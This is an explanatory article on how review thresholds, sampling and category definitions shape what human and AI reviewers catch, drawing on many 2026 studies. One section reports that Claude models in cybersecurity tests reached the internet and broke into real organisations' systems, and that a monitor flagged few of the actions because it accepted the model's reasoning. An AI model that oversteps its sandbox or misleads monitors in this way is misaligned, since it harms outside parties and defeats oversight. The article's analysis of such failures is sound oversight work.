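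The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Until April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters' blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Without logging, no flagged exchange reached review, and an empty review queue would have looked like a sign that nothing was wrong. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

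Some cut-offs that decide what gets reviewed don't look like thresholds, such as a limit on log length. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failed AI-agent runs but dropped seven whose logs were longer than 200,000 characters. They acknowledge that this skewed one of their two collections towards short runs. The limit does no harm if long runs fail in the same ways as short ones, but checking that requires reading long runs.

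### How a 95% catch rate can mean 57%

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A filter flags 300 outputs for review, including 60 of the bad ones. Reviewers catch 57 of those 60, which is 95% of the bad outputs they see but only 57% of all the bad outputs. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 60, because the filter missed the other 40.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
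|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged for review | 300 | 900 |
| Bad outputs among them | 60 | 85 |
| Bad outputs caught | 57 | about 81 |
| Reported catch rate | 95% | 95% |
| True catch rate | 57% | 81% |
| Bad outputs that get through | 43 | about 19 |
| Reviews per bad output caught | 5 | 11 |

The looser cut-off triples the number of reviews, from 300 to 900. The 600 extra reviews catch about 24 more bad outputs, or one for every 25 reviews, compared with one for every five among the first 300. Whether the extra reviews are worth doing depends on how much harm a missed bad output does. The reported rate is 95% with either cut-off, so it doesn't help with this decision.

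The obvious check is to review a random sample of the 9,700 unflagged outputs, of which 40 are bad. The chance that a sample of 500 contains none of them is about

(1 − 40/9,700)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Drawing without repeats lowers it slightly, to 12%, so about one time in eight the check finds no bad outputs and the strict cut-off looks fine. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 58 of the unflagged outputs were bad, the true catch rate would be below half, but a sample of 500 would still contain no bad outputs about one time in 20.

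On average the sample contains two bad outputs. Scaling up from two gives an estimate of 39 in the whole unflagged group, which is close to the true number, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 140. A check of this size will usually show that the filter misses some bad outputs, but it can't give a precise estimate of how many.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the reference test, for example because it is invasive, and patients who test positive on the test under study are more likely to receive it. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) explain in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that leaving the unverified patients out of the calculation makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

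The 10,000 outputs show both effects. Suppose the sample of 500 contains two bad outputs and reviewers make no mistakes. An analyst estimates the filter's accuracy from only the 300 flagged outputs and the 500 sampled ones. These 800 include 62 bad outputs, of which the filter flagged 60, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. The other 738 are good, and the filter passed 498 of them, so its specificity appears to be 67%. The filter's true sensitivity is 60%, and its true specificity is 98%.

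The analyst can correct the estimates by counting each sampled output as the 19.4 unflagged outputs it represents. The two bad ones then count as 39, and the estimates become 61% and 98%. This works because the analyst drew the sample at random and knows what fraction of the unflagged outputs it contains. Stahlmann and colleagues stress that a valid correction depends on knowing why some cases went unverified. If staff had picked 500 unflagged outputs that looked odd to them, nobody could know how many others each one represented.

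Checking flagged and unflagged outputs by different methods causes another bias, called differential verification bias. For example, an organisation might have people read the flagged outputs and an AI judge read the unflagged ones. If the two methods would give different verdicts on the same output, the resulting error can go in either direction.

### Choosing a cut-off by cost

*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that can either act or refer a decision to a human, proves a rule for two-way choices where an error costs more than a review. The agent should refer the decision whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the cost of a review and c₂ is the cost of an error. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the cut-off is 0.95, so a person should review every output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

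*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same trade-off to content moderation and chooses the cut-off using held-out data. The cost of review is easy to calculate there by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of an error is usually much harder to estimate, but it affects the cut-off just as much. If the error in the example really costs $400, people should review every output with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

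The rule also needs confidence scores that match how often the system is right, and confident systems are sometimes wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an AI judge that keeps its own verdict when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. On three public test sets, between 2.1% and 6.9% of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong by the supplied labels. On one set, RewardBench, these made up 21% of all its errors, and a 90% cut-off would miss all of them. On another, HaluEval, the share was 45%, but faulty labels account for much of that, so a threshold tuned on HaluEval would partly be tuned to labelling mistakes.

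Using too few labelled examples causes a different problem, because more cases than necessary are passed on. In a simulation, *JEV-as-a-Judge* set the cut-off from either 96 or 384 examples. Using the larger number reduced the typical share of cases passed on from 32% to 13% and the risk of error from 5.2% to 2.9%. With few examples, the method has to choose a cautious cut-off because there isn't enough evidence that a more permissive one is safe.

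### Fixed budgets and perfect reviewers

Many organisations can't afford to review every case where a review would be worth the cost, so they have to start from the number of reviews they can afford. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) use two cut-offs. The system rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one and sends those in between to a person. Their procedure looks for the pair that gives the best result for a given budget. If the only aim is to get as many cases right as possible, people should review those with a probability closest to 50%, where the system's guess is most likely to be wrong.

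In Muric and Minton's simulation of 10,000 cases, reviewing 20% gave an F1 score of about 0.93, and further review added less and less. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are right, and its maximum is 1.) On a real system for matching records, the estimated score was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. But they had no correct labels for those records, so they calculated the score from the system's own probabilities, assuming these were accurate. The estimate would have been just as high for an overconfident system.

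The framework also assumes that reviewers never err, a simplification that Muric and Minton state openly. If so, sending another case to a person can never make the result worse and only takes more time. The assumption is least plausible for the cases the framework selects, because cases that are hard for a classifier may well be hard for people too. *Act or Escalate?* makes the same assumption in another form, since it defines the right answer as whatever the human prefers.

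The best cut-off depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $40, reviewing an output is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, that threshold rises to 10%. The organisation should then review fewer outputs or, better, find out why its reviewers miss so many errors.

A looser cut-off may itself make reviewers miss more bad outputs, because it adds mostly good outputs to the queue and people miss a larger share of bad cases when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images.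 Taking the majority of seven votes raised the miss rate, because most voters were making the same mistake.

In the example with 10,000 outputs, bad ones make up 20% of the queue under the strict cut-off and only 9.4% under the looser one. The table assumes that reviewers catch 95% of them in both cases. If the catch rate fell below 67% under the looser cut-off, reviewers would catch fewer than the 57 bad outputs they catch under the strict one, with three times the workload. A fall that large may be unlikely with trained staff, and the students received no feedback during the main task, but anyone who loosens a cut-off should still measure the catch rate again. Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% among the practice cases that gave feedback,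 and misses fell.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online shops that sends a case to a person if it looks ambiguous or if neither of two AI models seems likely to get it right. The paper proves that its rule for choosing between the two models is optimal. The proof does not cover the decision to involve a person, which the developers tune separately to fit the review budget. A reader could easily miss this and credit the human-review threshold with more support than it has.

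### Putting approved outputs last

An organisation can rank all outputs and review from the top until the budget runs out, instead of fixing a cut-off in advance. The cut-off is then wherever the reviewers stop, and the ranking method affects which errors they never see.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, when reviewers could check only 144. One ranking put the answers most likely to be wrong first. Another also considered how serious an error was and how easily someone could fix it from the available evidence. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is close to the minimum because 144 reviews can't cover 360 errors. But the second ranking led to about 102 repairs, compared with 43 for the first.

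The gain came from concentrating on simple errors. In one run of the second ranking, 93% of the altered numbers were reviewed, but all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding fell below the cut-off. Park and colleagues had rated these overstatements twice as serious as a wrong number. When errors were weighted by severity, this ranking left more harm unreviewed than the simple one. Reviewers working through that queue would conclude that the system gets numbers wrong but never overstates a finding. The benchmark uses artificial errors and an unusually high error rate, so the exact figures won't carry over to ordinary use.

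*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to decide the order in which people review translations. FOLIO and MALLS are two datasets of English sentences with translations into formal logic. A hand check of samples from both found about 42% of the translations wrong in each sample. The judge marks each translation as right, wrong or uncertain and proposes a replacement for any it doesn't mark as right. People review the uncertain ones first, then those marked wrong, then those marked right. With the best model, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed 20% of it, and MALLS after 5%. People would have had to review 76% of either dataset to reach the same accuracy if they had checked the original translations in random order.

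Part of this improvement comes from the judge's replacements, which raise accuracy before any human review. The experiment also used a simulated human reviewer who corrected every error. Leaving the approved translations until last seems sensible because more than 97% of them were right, but under a tight budget they would never be reviewed, and their errors would stay in the dataset. The 97% figure is known only because people had already checked every translation by hand. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the judge on a small checked sample before using it on new data. That sample should include translations that the judge approved.

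### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

A much larger search shows how a boundary can keep cases out of a thorough review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". The models were supposed to attack simulated targets on a closed network, but the review found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems.

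Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs to review, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which reviewers could not have found by reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully.

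Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude, not a person, reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". That phrase sets another threshold, and Anthropic does not give a number for less severe cases.

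About 472 million transcripts remained unflagged. Few of them probably contain such incidents, because a model can hardly attack an outside system without some address appearing in its transcript. But in describing the search, Anthropic mentions no sample of the unflagged transcripts and gives no estimate of how often the first scan misses a real case. Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the scan misses few, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. The four are also not a random sample, since Anthropic originally found them by looking for internet access.

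The second stage could also have missed something among the 9.2 million. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The search did find this incident, so its second stage was not misled here, but an AI reviewer that accepts the explanation of the model under review can repeat that model's mistake.

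If four more incidents were hidden among the 472 million transcripts, a random sample of a million would miss all of them more than 99% of the time. A second search on a different basis would be more useful than random sampling. Network logs, for example, record connections whether or not the transcript mentions them, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

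### Testing a threshold

For most reviews, the first test is to vary the cut-off. Raising a routing cut-off requires no new reviews, because the organisation can recalculate its results without the items that score below the new cut-off. Lowering it requires new reviews, which would naturally start with items just below the current cut-off. A pass mark is easier to vary in both directions if reviewers recorded a score, not just a pass or fail.

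Sampling below the cut-off is more informative if the organisation divides the sample. In the example, the 600 outputs just below the strict cut-off contain 25 bad ones, while the remaining 9,100 contain 15. Of 500 checks, 200 could go to the first group and 300 to the second. The 200 checks would find about eight bad outputs on average and almost always at least one, so they would reliably show that the cut-off is too strict. The 300 checks would find none about 60% of the time. The filter does not detect the problems in bad outputs with very low scores, so finding these outputs requires a larger sample or a different filter.

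The first results of an audit can help reviewers decide which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) deals with statistical estimates based on labels assigned by an AI system, and audits both flagged and unflagged records. In one audit of 350 LinkedIn records, missed cases accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the next round of checks went to unflagged records. Small audits can also mislead. In an artificial dataset where missed cases caused 12% of the bias, an audit of 400 records put that share at 45%, and one of 1,500 put it at 21%.

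The number of bad outputs that get through matters if it changes the final judgement. Suppose the organisation will release the system only if no more than 20 bad outputs in 10,000 get through. Under the strict cut-off, the system passes if the organisation counts only the three bad outputs that reviewers saw and missed, but fails if it also counts the 40 below the cut-off. Under the looser cut-off, about 19 get through and the system passes. But if the longer queue reduced the reviewers' catch rate from 95% to 90%, between 23 and 24 would get through and the system would fail. The release decision then depends on a catch rate that nobody has measured at the new cut-off, so the organisation should measure it before deciding.

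## Defining the categories reviewers apply

Category definitions leave more room for interpretation than numeric thresholds. Reviewers who are told only to flag "harmful" or "misleading" answers have to decide for themselves where the category ends, and they often don't notice that they are making up a rule. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbot answers often confused the criteria and reinterpreted them by intuition. Some gave good marks to long answers with many references, even when the references were mediocre. Over the first two rounds, the raters became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

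Comparing reviewers' verdicts shows when they apply different rules of their own, but not when they all apply the same wrong rule. A model trained on their labels will learn the wrong rule too.

### Sixteen categories without definitions

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. Its 400,000 pages fall into 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. Its creators acknowledged in 2015 that the categories were "not perfectly distinct" but published no definitions.

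In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to define the categories before they could count errors. They read 1,000 pages from each category to see what it contained, drafted criteria, and revised them whenever a new kind of borderline page turned up. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked all 400,000 labels over about two years, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

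About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About 5.2% of all pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the pages labelled as letters, 3,253 were memos, but only 92 labelled as memos were letters, whereas careless slips would have gone in all directions. Budgets and invoices were confused both ways, with 1,846 corrections in one direction and 1,499 in the other. Larson and Leach attribute such errors to unspecified boundaries between categories, and they found the same pattern in the training, validation and test data.

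The 10.5% figure depends on the auditors' criteria. Cheques, for example, appeared under both budget and invoice. The auditors assigned them to budget because they made up 8.8% of the budget pages in the first reading and only 3.8% of the invoice pages. With 25,000 pages in each category, that rule makes roughly 950 invoice labels wrong. The opposite rule would have made about 2,200 budget labels wrong and raised the overall error rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The annotators also disagreed on some pages (kappa was 0.74 on a sample from five categories), so another careful team might have reached a somewhat different figure.

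### What models learn from the labels

The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which no model could reach by following the auditors' criteria. The auditors found errors in the labels of 4,317 of the 40,000 test pages. A model with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with only 480 labels, so it must reproduce at least 3,837 of those errors, or 89%. Some of those labels are defensible, because the page fits two categories. Memorization probably also contributes, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

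One recurring page contains only a notice that an image is not available online. Most copies are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each classified all 54 copies in the test data as advertisements, including 11 with a different label.

This is also why automated error detection works badly here. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on the labels and looks for those that contradict the model's predictions. If errors are rare and scattered, the model learns the right pattern and the errors stand out, but in RVL-CDIP the model learns the errors as part of the pattern. The auditors judged 11.8% of the test labels to be wrong or uncertain, whereas confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model. It flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and the model that best matched the original labels found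 the fewest. Since 40% to 57% of the flags were right, the method can help find individual errors, but it can't show how many there are.

A sample checked by people came much closer to the full review's result. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues read 16,000 training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review put that figure at 9.0%. An organisation that needs only the rate can therefore skip most of the reading, although some patterns, such as press releases split between two categories, became apparent only after annotators had seen many pages.

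### Where partial support begins

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 800 claims that peer reviewers made about scientific papers. Each claim is labelled as supported by the paper, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand, using detailed guidelines with examples, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96). The benchmark's automated labels matched their consensus on 271 of the 300. Of the 29 mismatches, 20 involved partial support, and only three were between "supported" and "not supported".

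That count is weaker evidence of a bad boundary than it seems. Partial support was the most common label, so about 65% of the mismatches would involve it even if the two sets of labels disagreed at random, and 69% actually did. The direction of the mismatches is more informative. In 15 of the 20, people had decided that the paper did or did not support the claim, and the automated label was "partially supported".

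The written definitions don't clearly separate "partially supported" from the categories on either side of it. A claim is partially supported if the paper supports only "a qualified or incomplete version" of it, such as a claim that a method outperforms all baselines when it outperforms most of them. But the paper contradicts that claim as stated, so the claim also meets the definition of "not supported". The definition also doesn't specify how small a qualification must be for a claim to count as supported, so the middle category needs a rule for each boundary.

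The choice of evidence matters more. The benchmark labels each of its 800 claims twice, once based on the authors' replies to the reviewers and once based on the paper itself. The same AI models produced both sets of labels, and a person settled the models' disagreements, yet the two sets agree on only 175 claims. Based on the replies, 310 claims were labeled partially supported, compared with 93 based on the papers. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues separated the two kinds of evidence deliberately, but a reviewer told only to check whether a claim is "supported" could reasonably use either.

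### Criteria that change as reviewers read

People often can't write a complete definition until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who used a tool to write automatic checks for a language model asked to extract well-known names from tweets. While grading its outputs, five of the nine wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

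The paper calls this "criteria drift". It also found that participants could use the same words to mean different rules. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained #Nike, the model should not extract Nike at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the # character, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

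Each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common such changes are or whether they stop with experience. In a field study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts similarly made their criteria for a chatbot more descriptive when they first reviewed the scoring guide. When they compared the chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores, they found that their assessments differed from the judge's rankings.

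In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether standards shift when the criteria stay fixed. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. The average score for that idea rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The researchers did not change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality. However, individual scores were so erratic that one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise.

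Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. The distinction matters because an organisation can deal with drift by updating the definition and regrading, whereas inconsistency calls for more ratings of each case. Anyone running a long review can use repetition in the same way, by putting a few old outputs back into the queue at intervals and seeing whether the verdicts change.

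### Categories that widen as cases become rare

A category can also change because its cases become less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for some students, but after the first 200 dots it fell in steps to 6% for the others. By the end, the second group was calling some ambiguous colours in the middle of the range blue, though it had earlier called them not blue.

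The first experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the effect appeared again in several variations. It persisted when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rare, and when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, students applied "blue" to a narrower range of dots. In another experiment, 48 students began to see more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. In the experiment closest to office work, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

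Such a shift can hide part of an improvement. Suppose 1,000 answers a month include 100 clearly misleading ones and 100 borderline ones, and reviewers flag all the clear cases and 20 of the borderline ones. A better model then reduces the clear cases to 20, but reviewers now flag 60 borderline answers. The total flagged falls by a third, from 120 to 80, although clear cases have fallen by 80%. If reviewers had still flagged only 20 borderline answers, the total would have fallen to 40.

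Later experiments have reproduced the widening, but not in every condition. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found it with psychiatric symptoms, though the effects were small. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people widened the category when nobody told them whether they were right, but narrowed it when they received feedback.

When people search for a visual target among other things, they usually become stricter about what counts as a target if targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent". Feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift. The average may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more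 willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing.

Many people who review AI outputs judge one item at a time and seldom learn whether they were right. These conditions resemble the ones in which reviewers' categories widen. But the students studied by Epping and colleagues also received no feedback during the main task, and they missed half of the rare cancerous cells. A manager therefore can't assume that categories will widen or that they will narrow, and has to check, for example with the repeated old cases.

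### When disagreement is information

Disagreement between reviewers may not always be a fault to repair. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests there may be no single "ground truth" for reviewers to find, and compares their work to that of courts, whose standards develop as new cases arrive. The two participants who disagreed about #Nike both wanted something sensible. In RVL-CDIP, 6.1% of the pages labelled as forms also fitted another category. A rule that forces reviewers to choose one category will make them agree, but the record will no longer show that the page fitted both.

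A tighter definition is the right remedy when something other than the reviewers' judgment settles the answer, as when the tax form requires a zero instead of a negative number. It is also right when an organisation has to treat similar cases alike and someone has the authority to choose a rule. For example, it hardly matters whether reviewers classify cheques as budgets or invoices, as long as they all do the same.

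Disagreement among reviewers is worth keeping when the question is how different people will understand or react to an output. If 40% of readers would take away something false from an answer, a majority label of "not misleading" hides a serious problem. In such cases, the record should include the individual verdicts and, where relevant, who gave them. Merging the disputed categories would raise the agreement figures without resolving the disagreement.

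Organisers can find out which situation they are in by giving two disagreeing reviewers the same evidence and asking them to explain their verdicts. One reviewer may have overlooked a fact, or the two may have read a word in the definition differently. If they agree on the facts and the wording but still disagree on the verdict, and each gives the same verdict again some weeks later, they probably differ in judgement.

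### Drafting a definition of "misleading answer"

Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers questions about travel policies, and reviewers have to flag any "misleading answer". One reviewer flags only false statements, another also flags omissions, and a third flags anything that sounds too confident.

Whoever writes the definition should read some answers first. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. For the insurer, 200 randomly chosen answers and a batch of customer complaints would be a reasonable start. The first draft might then be:

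> An answer is misleading if a customer who relied on it would probably believe something false about their cover, its cost or how to claim. This includes true statements that omit a condition relevant to that customer. Mistakes that would not affect these beliefs are recorded instead as "other factual error".

The last sentence provides a category for the excluded cases. Without one, reviewers have to put these cases in a category where they don't belong or leave them out, as with the 5.2% of RVL-CDIP pages that fit no category.

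Boundary cases come next, each with a verdict and a reason. In this example, the policy covers cancelled flights unless the cancellation was due to a strike.

| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer affected by a strike that the policy covers cancelled flights | Misleading | The omitted exception applies to this customer |
| Gives the same customer the same answer, but adds that exceptions apply | Misleading | The customer still can't tell that strikes are an exception |
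| Tells a customer whose flight was cancelled because of fog that the policy covers it | Not misleading | The omitted exception is irrelevant |
| Gives the wrong year for the insurer's founding | Other factual error | The mistake doesn't affect beliefs about the policy |

Reviewers also need an "unclear" option, and they should give a reason when they use it. In *Peerify*, "not determined" covers claims that depend on outside knowledge, claims that are too vague to check, and claims for which the paper has no relevant evidence. When the models judged claims against the papers, 359 of 800 received this label, but readers can't tell from the total alone whether the remedy is more documents or clearer claims. The insurer's reviewers could choose between "information missing" and "definition doesn't settle this". Someone who can change the definition should read every case given the second label.

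Two people who did not write the definition then label the same 100 new answers, without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they disagree on 14. In ten of these, the customer had asked a general question, so the reviewers could not tell which exceptions were relevant. The insurer fills this gap in the definition by requiring answers to general questions to mention the main exceptions. In another, one reviewer simply made a mistake. In the other three, both reviewers understand the rule but differ about what a customer would believe, so the insurer keeps both verdicts. A second trial needs new answers, because the reviewers have now discussed the first set.

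Two employees who know the policy well may agree on every answer and still overlook what confuses a newcomer. The insurer can test this by showing customers some of the answers and asking what they think the policy covers.

The revised definition gets a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why, and reviewers record the version with every verdict. The direction of the change determines which earlier cases need relabelling. Requiring general answers to mention exceptions widens the category, so the insurer has to recheck answers that passed under the old version. If the revision had narrowed the category, the insurer would have to recheck the flagged answers instead. If reviewers had passed 1,850 of 2,000 answers, the insurer would need to recheck only those of the 1,850 that responded to general questions. A text search can find many of them, but the insurer should also check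 a random sample of the rest for any the search missed. Until the relabelling is complete, a rise in flagged answers after the revision date may reflect only the new rule.

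## What reviewers catch and what they pass

A reviewer with correct reference answers, a sensible threshold and a clear definition can still pass a bad output. Many reviewers see a system's suggestion before they decide, and a wrong suggestion can mislead a careful reviewer, as a wrong figure in the case file can. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people correct wrong suggestions, and some also measured how often they reject good ones.

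### The same accuracy with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers. Three people judged each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

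Opportunity is the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, where a person could correct the model. Risk is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right, where a person could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Between people working alone and Sonnet, opportunity was 12.7% and risk was 15.5%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for people and 65.3% for Sonnet. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

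With AI help, people's overall accuracy hardly moved, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions, alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on all questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, alone | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
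| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Of the roughly 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone answered about 500 correctly, while people who saw Sonnet's candidates answered about 280 correctly. The people who saw the candidates made up for most of the difference with about 190 extra right answers on questions that Sonnet also got right, but those add little for an organisation that already has Sonnet's answer.

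The right answer was often on the list. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of deception and 16% in a test of which reply a user had preferred. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply following its ranking. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three people who worked alone called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates did not.

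The comparison was observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also scored the models on separate answers, not on the suggestions people saw. On two of the eight datasets, the scored models could search the web while the assisting models could not. That difference may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those two datasets when people saw Sonnet's candidates.

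The reference answers also add some uncertainty, since Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with label accuracy as low as 90%. One transcript contained the data theft that the model described, even though people had apparently over-relied on the model's verdict of "suspicious". The label seems to have recorded only whether the theft succeeded.

### When the system gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students with an AI whose accuracy fell as they used it. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants had learned beforehand that it had been 96% accurate in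 validation.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants agreed with 42% of its wrong recommendations. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their diagnosis. This did not improve their final accuracy, which was 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first diagnoses had not become significantly less accurate during the session, so they were replacing correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker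 and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

A real system would rarely fall to zero accuracy. Another fault in the last block was that the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in an earlier experiment. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Sánchez (2026) gives the details in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced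 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because systems in clinical use have a far lower error rate than 12 in 40.

An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. In an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that the readers looked at these images less often and for shorter periods.

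AI help may still do more good than harm. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. If a system is usually right and readers can easily inspect what it flags, it can help them find more cancers than it causes them to miss. The overall detection rate doesn't measure how many cancers they miss because of the system.

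### Rejecting correct advice

In the first block of the heart-sound trial, people with AI help were right 81% of the time, while the AI alone was right 90% of the time. They must have rejected about 10% of the AI's correct recommendations if they never corrected its one mistake, and about 21% if they always corrected it. By the end of the trial, the same people were accepting bad advice.

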